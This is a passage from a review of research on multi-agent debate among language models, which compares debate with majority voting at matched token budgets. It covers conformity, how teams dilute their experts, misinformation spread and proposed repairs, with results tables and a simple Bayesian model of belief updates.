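Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran a much larger test with a matched number of answers. They used 23 open models from eleven families, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. For each model, three agents debated for three rounds, and the control was a majority vote over nine independent answers sampled at the same spread of temperatures. Every method answered the same 100 problems per task. The tasks included MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

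| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% | 81.9% |

Debate was clearly better than one agent on three of the four tasks, but it had no advantage over a vote among nine answers. The vote was 2.3 points ahead on CommonsenseQA, and the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on the other three tasks.

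Debate generated 1.06 times as many tokens as the vote, but counting the tokens read as well, it used 3.4 times as many and took 1.6 times as long. At that ratio, the debate's tokens would have been enough for a vote among about 31 answers. The vote did as well or better with fewer tokens, so for these models and tasks the test rules out any gain of practical size from discussion.

Discussion improved answers on balance, with agents switching from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. But a vote among the same number of independent answers was at least as accurate.

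Nearly all of the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds for ten teams, each made up of three different models. A vote over the teams' first answers scored 84.6%. The score was 87.2% after one exchange, then 87.4%, 87.5% and 87.0% after two, three and four. On CommonsenseQA, the score fell from 81.0% after the first exchange to 78.6% after the fourth. Someone who has decided to run a debate anyway can stop after agents have read each other's answers once.

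#### Personas and mixed teams

Ferreira and colleagues tested the hypothesis that debate works through cognitive diversity, so that agents who think differently should gain more from talking. They first gave each agent a persona in its prompt, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, a Soviet-era bureaucrat or a forensic pathologist. For each model, they picked from fifty personas the team whose descriptions were furthest apart in the model's own internal representation. These teams did worse than plain debaters (last column of the table).

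That result alone doesn't show whether the diversity or the personas themselves lowered accuracy, so they built eleven teams for each model, ranging from three near-identical personas to the most diverse trio. The near-identical personas were the most harmful, lowering accuracy by 4.3 points on school math, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. As the personas became more diverse, accuracy stayed flat or recovered a little. So playing any role lowers a small model's accuracy, and diversity recovers some of the loss. The loss was smaller for more capable models. These personas were unrelated to the tasks, which may be why Choi and colleagues' doctor and psychologist personas did better on medical questions.

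Varying the sampling temperature made almost no difference either. Nine votes at one temperature scored within half a point of nine votes spread over a range of temperatures.

The third kind of diversity was different models in one team, which many people consider the best hope for debate. Ferreira and colleagues had 80 teams of three models debate for three rounds and compared each with a vote over nine independent answers, three from each of the same models. Debate scored 1.04 points lower than the vote on average (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61) and 0.93 points lower on a second set of problems. It won outright in 83 of 320 combinations of team and task. For teams of five agents drawn from four models, debate tied with the vote.

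Mixing models did help in some cases. In 19 combinations of team and task, a weak or middling team's debate beat its best member by ten points or more. Across those cases, debate added 13.5 points to the best member's score, while a vote over the same models added 16.4. This suggests that the benefit of a mixed team comes from combining the models' answers, since the vote captures it without discussion. These are the most favourable of several hundred cases, so an arbitrary mixture shouldn't be expected to gain ten points.

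#### Two errors in the measurement

In a debate, the text each agent has to read grows with every round. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per answer, but five of the 23 models ran with context windows (the maximum text a model can hold at once) of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the transcript filled the window, agents returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% with a 16,000-token window and 82% with a 131,000-token one.

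Before Ferreira and colleagues noticed this, debate appeared to trail the temperature-matched vote by 1.84 points. After they reran every affected case with the larger window, the difference was 0.06 points. The table above uses the corrected runs. Older studies that report a deficit for debate with long-reasoning models are worth checking for empty answers before anyone relies on them.

On the hardest questions, from GPQA, a token limit at first made debate look better than the vote. Debate led by four points in a pilot with seven models and by 3.2 points with all 23, though the second lead was not statistically significant. The software had limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking. This hurt the vote more, because independent agents ran out of tokens in the middle of a derivation, while debaters in later rounds could start from a peer's answer and finish early. With the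 full 40,960 tokens, a single agent scored 49.1%, debate 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

In the corrected runs, debate had one advantage over the vote. Its agents wrote only about 60% as many tokens, because agents that have read a worked answer reason for less time. However, they had to read more, and third-round prompts were over 100,000 tokens for those that reasoned longest.

Ferreira and colleagues also had the models write biographies of computer scientists, and judges checked each claim against a reference article. The debaters' claims were right 55.6% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the claims in nine independent biographies. This is weaker evidence than the rest because biographies can't be put to a vote. The score instead pools the claims from all nine texts, which by itself reduces the effect of a bad draft.

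### Matching tokens instead of answers

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a small test that counted every token. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The debate scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, enough for about 22 independent answers. A vote among sixteen independent answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens per question. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 points in favour of the debate, so a small benefit from discussion remains possible. A mixture-of-agents system, in which another model call reads the agents' answers and writes the final one, scored 7.2 points lower than a vote that used the same number of tokens.

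Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied what happens when reading takes space away from thinking. They gave each agent a fixed window of $W$ tokens for everything it reads and writes. With $n$ agents, a question of $q$ tokens, peer messages of $m$ tokens each and a small overhead $c$, a debater has

$$g = W - q - (n-1)m - c$$

tokens left to reason in. With a 2,000-token window, a 200-token question and four messages of 300 tokens, that is less than 600 tokens. An agent that reads nobody else has almost 1,800. For debate to come out ahead, what the agents learn from each other has to be worth more than the reasoning they give up.

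One study tested five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on four tasks, with many window sizes and group sizes. The vote matched or beat the debate in 93% of 980 settings. It was significantly better in 57%, and the debate was significantly better in 0.5%. Much of the vote's advantage comes from settings with tight windows. With Qwen2.5-7B on school math, the vote led by 42 points when the window was 1,200 tokens, where many debaters had hardly any room to answer. From 6,000 tokens upwards, the difference was less than a point, which fits the near-ties that Ferreira and colleagues found once their windows were large enough. Most of the 93% is therefore irrelevant to a system with ample space, where the two methods roughly tie but debate uses more tokens. Debate can also do worse than one agent working alone, as in a case reported in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026).

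*PACE* also reanalyses nine published studies, including those of Choi and Smit. Multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 points lower than a vote or a rival with a matched budget, and they failed to come out ahead in 74% of comparisons. The gap was only 1.2 points in the studies that enforced an explicit limit, for example on reasoning tokens or steps. In the largest of these, by Tran and Kiela, multi-agent systems trailed by 0.7 points, but they led by 0.2 when a "multi-agent" condition that amounts to a single agent revising its own work was excluded. Multi-agent systems therefore seem to perform about as well as their rivals when the budget is well enforced.

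The nine studies are not a fair sample of the literature, since six are audits by sceptics. The only study with a positive average, by Wunderlich and colleagues, has debate ahead by 2 points, but it contributes just two comparisons. *PACE* takes both from published curves of accuracy against compute, without matching the cost of each question. New debate methods also tend to look best in the paper that proposes them. For example, a method in the audit from Ke and colleagues was 8.9 points ahead of their own baselines but 2.4 points behind in a later audit by others.

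### The best evidence for debate

In theory, debate could help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two mathematical analyses. In Choi and colleagues' model, debate doesn't change an agent's expected accuracy, while Hu and others (2025) prove that in their model debate can outperform a majority vote. The models make different assumptions about how agents respond to what they read, so experiments are needed to determine which is closer to the truth.

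*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest experiment at a stated matched budget. It compares a vote among twenty answers with a debate among four agents, scored after the third round. The debate scored higher with both models, averaging 74.8% against the vote's 71.6% for Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% against 58.2% for OLMo-3-7B.

Those averages give equal weight to eight test sets, though five have only 60 questions each. On one of those five, a set of moral questions, Qwen got 30% right by voting and 50% by debating, a difference of twelve questions. Without that set, Qwen's advantage from debate falls from 3.2 points to 0.8. OLMo's remains, at 2.4 points, but a good part of it comes from four questions on computer science and six on accounting.

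Both models also gained more than three points on GPQA, where Ferreira and colleagues saw a lead of the same size disappear when they removed a cap on thinking. Zhao and colleagues repeated the debates with five random seeds and the same sampling settings, but those repeats compare different kinds of debate and leave out the vote. In the main comparison, the sampling settings differ between methods.

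Zhao and colleagues improve debate by using agents that differ slightly. They add a little random noise to the model's weights to make many variants, then choose four that tend to solve different questions. One version makes this choice without correct answers and averages 76.2% with Qwen and 61.5% with OLMo. The versions that use correct answers score 76.5% to 77.0% with Qwen and 62.1% to 62.6% with OLMo. Zhao and colleagues also held a vote among variants chosen by their accuracy on training questions. It scored 75.5% with Qwen, almost four points above the ordinary vote, and 60.7% with OLMo. Most of Qwen's improvement over ordinary voting therefore came from making the agents different, though the debate may have added another point or two.

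Another of their experiments separates the effect of discussion from that of judging. The debates end with a vote, after which a judge decides. Accuracy was 76.5% when this step was applied to the agents' first answers, and 78.3% and 78.5% when it was applied after two and three rounds of discussion. Discussion therefore gave the judge better answers to work with. But the later rounds also required generating more answers, so the experiment doesn't show that discussion is a better use of tokens than more independent attempts. Zhao and colleagues write that their results don't show that debate is better than voting in general.

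Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, report the most consistent wins over a vote. They sampled ten answers and started the debate from the five that differed most, rather than from five random answers, which makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer. They also trained the model with reinforcement learning to attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer and to use the other agents' scores. On six benchmarks, with MMLU scored in three ways, debate with both changes beat the majority vote every time, for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen, accuracy rose from 90.8% to 93.2% on school math and from 54.8% to 61.9% on formal logic. Ordinary debate lost to the vote more often than it won in the same experiments.

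The vote in this comparison used five answers. The debate started with ten candidates and added four rounds of five answers, and its model had extra training that the voters lacked. By the rule from *PACE*, the result can't establish a gain at equal cost. More votes from copies of a 7B model would probably not have added seven points on formal logic, so some of the advantage may well be real. Comparing the debate with thirty votes from the trained model, each weighted by its confidence, would test this.

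Hu and colleagues compared a single answer, a vote among three answers, and a debate between two agents with a moderator, limiting each method to 960 generated tokens.

| | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| School math, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| School math, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

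Debate has the best score in one row of four. Even there, the ceiling was equal but the spending was not. A typical debate on MuSiQue used 400 to 500 tokens and a typical vote around 100 or fewer. On school math, the debaters had only 192 tokens each for their first answers, which may be too few to work through a problem. (The vote's 74.7% for Ministral is odd as well, and Hu and colleagues suspect a badly chosen temperature.)

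Debate was most useful where the three votes all differed. On the 74 such questions for Llama, the vote was right 16% of the time and debate 35%. A system that votes first and debates only these questions scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, both slightly above the best single method. Neither improvement is statistically significant, and the test covers only 300 questions, but this system requires less computation than debating every question. It can't help when all three votes agree on the same wrong answer, which happened in two thirds of the cases where debate would have corrected Llama's vote.

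### Would larger models change the result?

Most of these matched tests used open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a leading model at the time but far less capable than current frontier models. Researchers chose small open models because they are cheap enough for thousands of control runs and let other people repeat the experiments. Ferreira and colleagues add that a frontier model already gets almost everything right on the usual benchmarks, which leaves nothing for debate to improve. That is true of school math, but frontier models still fail many other problems, and debate could be tested on those at a higher price.

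Stronger models may gain more from discussion. Zhao and colleagues saw no gain over the rounds of a debate with Qwen2.5-3B but a steady gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. In Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams, debate did worse than a vote mainly among the middling and weak teams. Teams of three strong models did slightly better with debate (93.7%) than with a vote (93.2%). Their largest model, Llama-4-Scout, also did better in a debate with very diverse personas than in a vote, by four points on MMLU and two on CommonsenseQA. Each of these effects is small or rests on a single model, and a stronger model also makes each independent answer better. The results justify testing debate again on a frontier model, but not using several times the tokens for it by default.

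A builder can run that test on a few hundred questions with known answers. The questions should be hard enough that a single agent often fails. The vote should get at least as many answers as the debate generates, and preferably as many as could be generated with the debate's total tokens. It also helps to count empty and cut-off answers on both sides, since in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments those errors were enough to create a deficit for debate in one case and a lead in the other.

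## Why does discussion add so little, and how does it do harm?

Discussion raises accuracy only if reading other agents' answers shifts agents toward the right answer more often than away from it. Choi and colleagues proved that in a simple model of debate these shifts cancel exactly. Real debates sometimes raise accuracy and sometimes lower it, and several studies from 2026 examine how they lower it.

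### Why the average belief does not move

In the model, an agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the agent's total weight. Choi and colleagues call this probability the agent's belief in the answer. Suppose five identical agents each put a weight of 3 on Mercury, the right answer to the planet question, and 2 on Venus. Each agent's belief in Mercury is then 60%.

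In a round of debate, each agent reads all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. (Statisticians call these weights Dirichlet parameters, and adding counts to them is a standard Bayesian way to learn from examples.) Each agent answers Mercury 60% of the time, so on average three of the five answers are Mercury and two are Venus. The expected weight therefore rises from 3 to 6 for Mercury and from 2 to 4 for Venus, which leaves Mercury at 60%.

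A single debate can go either way:

| Mercury answers among the five | Probability | New weights | New belief in Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 8 to 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 26% | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| 3 | 35% | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| 2 | 23% | 5 to 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 4 to 6 | 40% |
| 0 | 1% | 3 to 7 | 30% |

Belief rises in about a third of debates and falls in about a third, and the average over all of them is exactly 60%. The same holds for any starting point. If an agent's weights add up to $W$, its belief in the right answer is $p$, and it reads $n$ answers from agents with the same belief, then its expected belief after the round is

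$$\frac{pW + np}{W + n} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a series of fair bets.

The theorem concerns the average agent, and debate can make the team's vote slightly less accurate. Before any debate, five agents who are each right 60% of the time vote correctly 68.3% of the time. After one round, all five have the same new belief, so they have all improved or all got worse. Because their answers are now less independent, their next vote is right only 66.7% of the time, averaged over the rows of the table.

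The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, which is true of identical agents that all read each other. In a mixed team, individual beliefs change. Suppose one agent starts at 4 to 1 for the right answer, another starts at 2 to 3, and each reads both answers. On average 1.2 of the two answers are right, so the stronger agent's belief falls from 80% to 74%, the weaker agent's rises from 40% to 46%, and their average stays at 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that this average is a martingale if all agents read each other and have the same total weight, so debate in this model can help weak agents only at the expense of strong ones.

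They also tracked the average accuracy of five debating agents over five rounds and describe the curves as essentially flat. For Qwen2.5-7B, this is true of professional medicine, where accuracy stayed at about 80%, but accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic and from 77.4% to 72.9% on school math. The curves also seem to begin after the first exchange, since the average agent starts at 54% on arithmetic, where a single Qwen agent scored 81%. If so, the biggest change was a drop in accuracy before the first point on the curve. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that practical debates can depart from the martingale. It treats the martingale as a null model, the pattern to expect if agents merely mix each other's answers, which seems the best use of the theorem.

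### When an argument is worth more than an answer

In the model, an agent counts its peers' answers and ignores their reasoning. This is a strong assumption, because reasoning is the main thing debate adds to a vote. On the planet question, an answer of "Mercury" with no explanation is just one more vote. But if a peer points out that Venus spends long stretches on the far side of the Sun, an agent can check that and drop Venus even if four peers chose it.

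*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) formalizes this condition for two agents that argue in front of a judge. Debate can improve the judge's decision if the messages contain information about the right answer beyond the agents' initial answers. For that, the agents need to disagree at the start and be more persuasive when arguing for the right answer.

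*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a corresponding term to the counting model. Besides counting answers, an agent forms a "private critique" of what it has read. If training makes this critique favour the right answer by at least some fixed amount, the expected belief in that answer rises from round to round. In the example above, a critique that adds one unit to Mercury's weight changes the expected 6 to 4 into 7 to 4, or 64% for Mercury. A fluent argument for Venus could also add the unit to Venus's weight, giving 6 to 5, or 55% for Mercury. The second case does occur, according to *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026), which analyses debates on math problems and reports that an agent's belief can shift toward a wrong answer even when its peers' solutions contain useful information.

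It's hard to measure what peers contribute, because agents also change their answers without them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested five GPT-4o agents on 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which they had disagreed. Each agent reconsidered every question separately with no input from peers, with only their answers, and with both their answers and reasoning. With no peer input, agents changed their answers in 1,923 of 5,200 cases. If we only compared answers before and after a debate, we would attribute all of those changes to the discussion.

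### Ten copies and two controls

*The Cost of Consensus*, by Bertalanič and Fortuna, includes controls for this. Teams of ten copies of one model worked for three rounds and then voted. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school math problems with large, unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard, which the researchers selected from five difficult MMLU subjects. In the debate condition, each agent read its nine peers' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the self-correction condition, each agent got the same kind of instruction to revise and saw its own previous answer but nothing from its peers. In a third condition, agents read peers' reasoning about different problems.

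| Accuracy after three rounds | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

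Self-correction scored higher than debate in every row, although the differences for Llama are small enough to be noise. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens. In five of the six rows, agents did better after reading reasoning about other problems than after reading their peers' reasoning about the same problem. Agents may have picked up useful arithmetic steps from some of the unrelated reasoning, but that doesn't explain why relevant reasoning was no better.

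The prompts called for answers of at most four lines, and peers saw only about 140 tokens of each. That leaves little room for a checkable argument, so this experiment is probably closer to the counting model than a debate with full solutions would be.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the losses to conformity, to peers' reasoning that disrupts correct work, and to votes that discard correct answers. The mix of causes differs from model to model.

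#### Conformity

On MMLU-Hard, 85.5% of the Qwen agents' final answers and 70.2% of the Llama agents' matched the most common answer of the previous round. These figures seem to include agents that already held that answer, so they overstate how often agents gave way. The rise in agreement is better evidence that they did. After debate, on average 90.1% of a Qwen team gave the same answer, compared with 81.7% after self-correction. For Llama the figures were 79.6% and 64.0%. Despite this greater agreement, debate did not make the teams more accurate.

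Agents conform even when they read only a few peers. On GSM-Hard, 69.4% of Qwen agents' answers matched the majority when they read two peers, and 73.4% when they read all nine. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 95.4%, and no team changed its answer between the second and third rounds. That model scored 58.6% with debate and 63.0% with self-correction.

An agent that gives way to the majority may still retain the information behind its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of four models on questions that require an intermediate fact. Agents that had switched to the majority's answer still represented the fact from their original reasoning. Adding that representation back into the activations restored the original answer in two Qwen models but not in Gemma. Qwen3.5-4B also gave way 89% of the time when it could not see its earlier answer, compared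 with 8% when it could. Debate protocols should therefore keep each agent's previous answer in its history.

#### Correct reasoning destabilised

The worst case was Ministral on GSM-Hard. After reading their peers' responses, agents with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time, while agents with a wrong answer corrected it only 10.7% of the time. The debating team scored 20.7%, compared with 24.7% for a single agent and 48.3% for the same model with self-correction.

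In the other five combinations of model and task, agents abandoned right answers 7% to 21% of the time. Qwen agents corrected wrong answers at a higher rate (19%) than they abandoned right ones (7% on GSM-Hard and 13% on MMLU-Hard), so peers did help them, but reviewing their own work a second and third time helped more.

A length limit caused part of the damage. With 350 tokens per answer, 82% of Ministral's final-round answers on MMLU-Hard were cut off before stating a result, and debate trailed self-correction by 26 points. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens, the limit used in the table, cut the difference to three points. But the limit can't explain the collapse on GSM-Hard, where at most 0.9% of outputs lacked a readable answer.

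#### Correct answers outvoted

After the Ministral debates on GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 53.0% of problems, but the vote returned it on only 20.7%. That 32.3-point gap was the largest for any debating team. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was 13.7 points for Qwen, 19.0 for Ministral and 24.3 for Llama.

Bertalanič and Fortuna blame conformity for these gaps, but on MMLU-Hard the gaps were larger after self-correction, at 21.0, 22.7 and 41.7 points. Debate narrows the gap by removing right answers from the pool. At least one Llama agent was right on 89.3% of the questions after self-correction and on 69.3% after debate. This loss is worse than a bad vote because an orchestrator can replace the vote with a better method but can't select an answer that no agent still gives.

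In 100 cases with Ministral, a self-correcting team solved a problem that the debating team got wrong. In 96 of these, at least one debater had the right answer in the first round. In 56, most of the debaters did, so a majority vote before the discussion would have given the right answer.

One model, Qwen3-8B, did better. It reasons at length before it answers, and it scored 90% on MMLU-Hard after debate, 87% after self-correction and 86% by a vote over the first answers. On GSM-Hard, debate scored lowest, at 72.0%, against 73.6% for self-correction and 73.0% for the vote. With 100 questions per task, these differences amount to a few questions. Qwen3-8B also changed its answers in only 2% to 6% of cases, so peers had less opportunity to help or harm.

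### Teams that dilute their experts

Copies of one model have no expert among them, but Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied teams whose members differ in what they know. Four agents answered individually, discussed the problem openly for four rounds in random speaking order, then voted. On five benchmarks, the teams mixed stronger and weaker models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers also used ranking exercises from research on human groups, where they could choose which agent was the expert. In the Moon Survival exercise, agents ranked 15 items by their importance to a stranded crew and were scored on how far their ranking was from NASA's. One agent received NASA's reasoning.

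In the main result, teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. On the benchmarks, however, "best member" means whichever agent was right on each question, so the target is oracle accuracy, which no single model reaches.

| | Vote without discussion | Team | Best single model | Team told who the expert is | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
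| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |

The teams never beat the best single model. They were within two points of it on four benchmarks and 10.5 points behind on MATH-500, so a user who already knows which model is strongest gains nothing from adding the other three. Unlike most of the debates among small models, the teams beat the vote on every benchmark. A vote counts the weakest member's answer as much as the strongest's, and these teams deliberately combined models of unequal strength. Each benchmark had only 100 questions.

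#### Finding the expert or using one

A team can do worse than its expert because it doesn't recognise who the expert is or because it doesn't use the expert's knowledge. To separate the two, Pappu and colleagues told some teams who the expert was. Any improvement shows how much teams lost by not recognising the expert, and the remaining gap between team and expert shows how much they lost by not using the expert's knowledge.

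On two of the three ranking exercises, telling teams who the expert was made almost no difference. On Moon Survival, the teams' error was 79% larger than the expert's when they had to find the expert themselves and 82% larger when they were told. On Lost at Sea, a similar exercise about a shipwreck, the figures were 56% and 59%. Naming the expert did help on the third exercise, in which teams rank candidates for student body president, cutting the excess error from 99% to 74%. When each agent was the expert on a different candidate, naming them all cut it from 66% to 17%. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that human teams match their expert once they know who it is.

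The benchmark results are more mixed. Telling the agents which of them was the expert closed about 80% of the gap to oracle accuracy on SimpleQA, about 75% on MATH-500, 55% on GPQA, 41% on Humanity's Last Exam, and none of it on MMLU-Pro. No deployed system could receive this hint, since it comes from the answer key. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is using the expert. That fits the single-expert ranking exercises, which ran on two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, but on SimpleQA and MATH-500 the larger difficulty was knowing whom to believe.

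#### Compromise and team size

To find out what goes wrong, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro classify the turns in transcripts where the team knew which member was the expert. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of its labels. In one Moon Survival discussion, non-experts wanted to move a portable heating unit up the list. The expert refused, explaining that the crew was on the sunlit side of the Moon and that spacesuits regulate temperature. Another agent praised both arguments and proposed eighth place as a compromise.

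Teams whose non-experts made more such compromises had larger errors relative to the expert (a correlation of 0.55 on Moon Survival), and teams whose non-experts deferred more had smaller ones (−0.44). Errors were also larger where the expert made concessions. The pattern on Lost at Sea was similar but not statistically significant. These correlations can't establish that compromise caused the errors, but moving an item from a good position halfway toward a bad one increases the error.

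Teams fell further short of their expert as they grew from two to four to eight agents. This happened on every ranking exercise, whether or not the team knew who the expert was. The counting model predicts this too, because an expert supplies half of the answers in a team of two and an eighth in a team of eight. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages the habit, but they didn't compare trained models with their untrained versions.

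### Saboteurs and honest mistakes

The same dilution can protect a team. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group, while the other agents had no special information. On both Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, performance hardly fell, whatever the size of the team. They suggest that discussion dilutes a saboteur's contribution just as it does an expert's. But they didn't test the same team without discussion. A vote or an average of separate rankings also limits the influence of one bad member, so the test can't show that talking helped.

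*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) compares a discussion among three agents with a vote among three independent answers. None of the agents tries to deceive, but one, two or all three of them read a false passage about the question and treat it as background. The same number of agents read the passage in the discussion and in the vote. The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B on questions that tested factual knowledge, moral judgement and commonsense reasoning.

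With one misled agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when the debate itself ended in a vote. In a vote, the two agents who haven't read the misleading passage outvote the third, but in a discussion the third sometimes persuades one of them. Debate's apparent resistance to a single misled member comes mostly from the other two outnumbering it, and the same is probably true of its resistance to the saboteur.

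With two or three misled agents, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points. The gains appeared on all three kinds of question for GLM and GPT-OSS, but with Llama, debate did worse than the vote on commonsense reasoning. More votes would hardly have helped in these cases, since most would have come from misled agents. Becker and colleagues kept only the passages that two other models had judged misleading, so the figures apply to unusually effective misinformation.

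Agents that hadn't read the passage switched to a misled peer's answer no more often than to the answer of any other peer they disagreed with. But a misled agent disagreed with 50% to 93% of its peers, compared with only 7% to 39% for an ordinary agent, so the false answer had many more opportunities to spread. The group also adopted the misled agent's answer more often when that agent spoke last (24% to 62% of the time) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

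True information spread better than false information on the commonsense questions. One agent with a correct passage gave the group 48% to 81% of the benefit of three such agents, while one agent with a false passage did 25% to 28% of the harm of three. If agents only counted answers, the two shares should be about the same. The gap is some of the best evidence that arguments influence agents beyond the number of agents giving each answer, and that correct arguments influence them more. The gap was smaller on factual questions, and GLM showed none there.

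### Repairs and how far they work

Debate can improve on the martingale only if right answers influence agents more than wrong ones do. Choi and colleagues tested this by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B agents averaged 82.9% over seven benchmarks, six points above a vote on their first answers. Since freezing requires the answer key, this is an upper limit for such methods. The practical versions, which pull agents toward the previous round's majority, did no better than the vote.

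#### Stated confidence

Confidence is one possible stand-in for the answer key. Zhu and colleagues proved that the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents weight each answer by its author's stated confidence, and if confident answers are right more often. Take the agent at 3 to 2 again and suppose that three of the five answers it reads are right. If right answers come with a confidence of 8 out of 10 and wrong ones with 6, the new weights are

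$$3 + 3 \times 0.8 = 5.4 \quad\text{and}\quad 2 + 2 \times 0.6 = 3.2,$$

and the belief rises from 60% to 62.8%.

Models' stated confidence is much less useful without special training. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen agents reported an average confidence of 99.1 out of 100 when right and 97.6 when wrong. With those numbers, the same calculation gives 60.2%. The gap between right and wrong agents' confidence was smaller after debate than after self-correction.

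Zhu and colleagues' training therefore rewards the model both for right answers and for accurate confidence. For a confidence $w$ between 0 and 1, the confidence reward is proportional to $\log w$ if the answer is right and $\log(1-w)$ if it is wrong, so an agent maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. To isolate the effect of confidence, they also trained a model to combine peers' answers without the confidence reward. With diverse starting answers in both cases, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 75.1% over their eight benchmarks with trained confidence and 73.1% without it, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 70.6% and 69.3%. The plain vote averaged 72.6% and 68.1%. So trained confidence added one or two points, in a debate that generates many more answers than the vote.

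Starting from diverse answers raised the share of Qwen debates with at least one right first answer from 79% to 91%. Zhu and colleagues' proof that diverse starting answers improve the final result assumes that a debate with more distinct answers is more likely to end with the right one. That assumption is doubtful if agents mainly count how many others gave each answer, because choosing the five most varied answers out of ten discards the information about which answer was most common.

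#### Filtered messages

Another approach is to limit which messages agents read, most obviously by using confidence scores to filter them. But these scores are unreliable, so filtering may even increase blind conformity, according to *Group Perspective Matters* (2026).

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, filter for disagreement instead. Before each round, an extra model call selects the agents whose responses differ most from each other and from the majority, and the program forwards those responses unchanged. Each message also includes an uncertainty score computed from the model's token probabilities, and every prompt includes the previous majority answer. They tested four agents on six benchmarks with four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

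| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 52.9% | 54.3% | 72.2% | 68.9% |
| Keep the most confident half | 52.0% | 58.0% | 71.5% | 61.4% |
| Vote without debate | 49.9% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 68.5% |
| Keep the answers that disagree | 55.9% | 64.0% | 74.4% | 71.1% |

Keeping the answers that disagree gave the best average for every model, one to six points above the vote. Keeping the most confident half did worse than ordinary debate for three of the four models. With eight agents, the disagreement filter forwarded 23% to 32% fewer messages for the two Qwen models and two tasks where the researchers counted them. The comparison slightly favours the debates, because each debate score is the better of two rounds and the vote again used fewer answers. The filter could also do harm when the majority is right, because agents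 in the majority may then read mostly dissenting answers.

#### A warning and a checker

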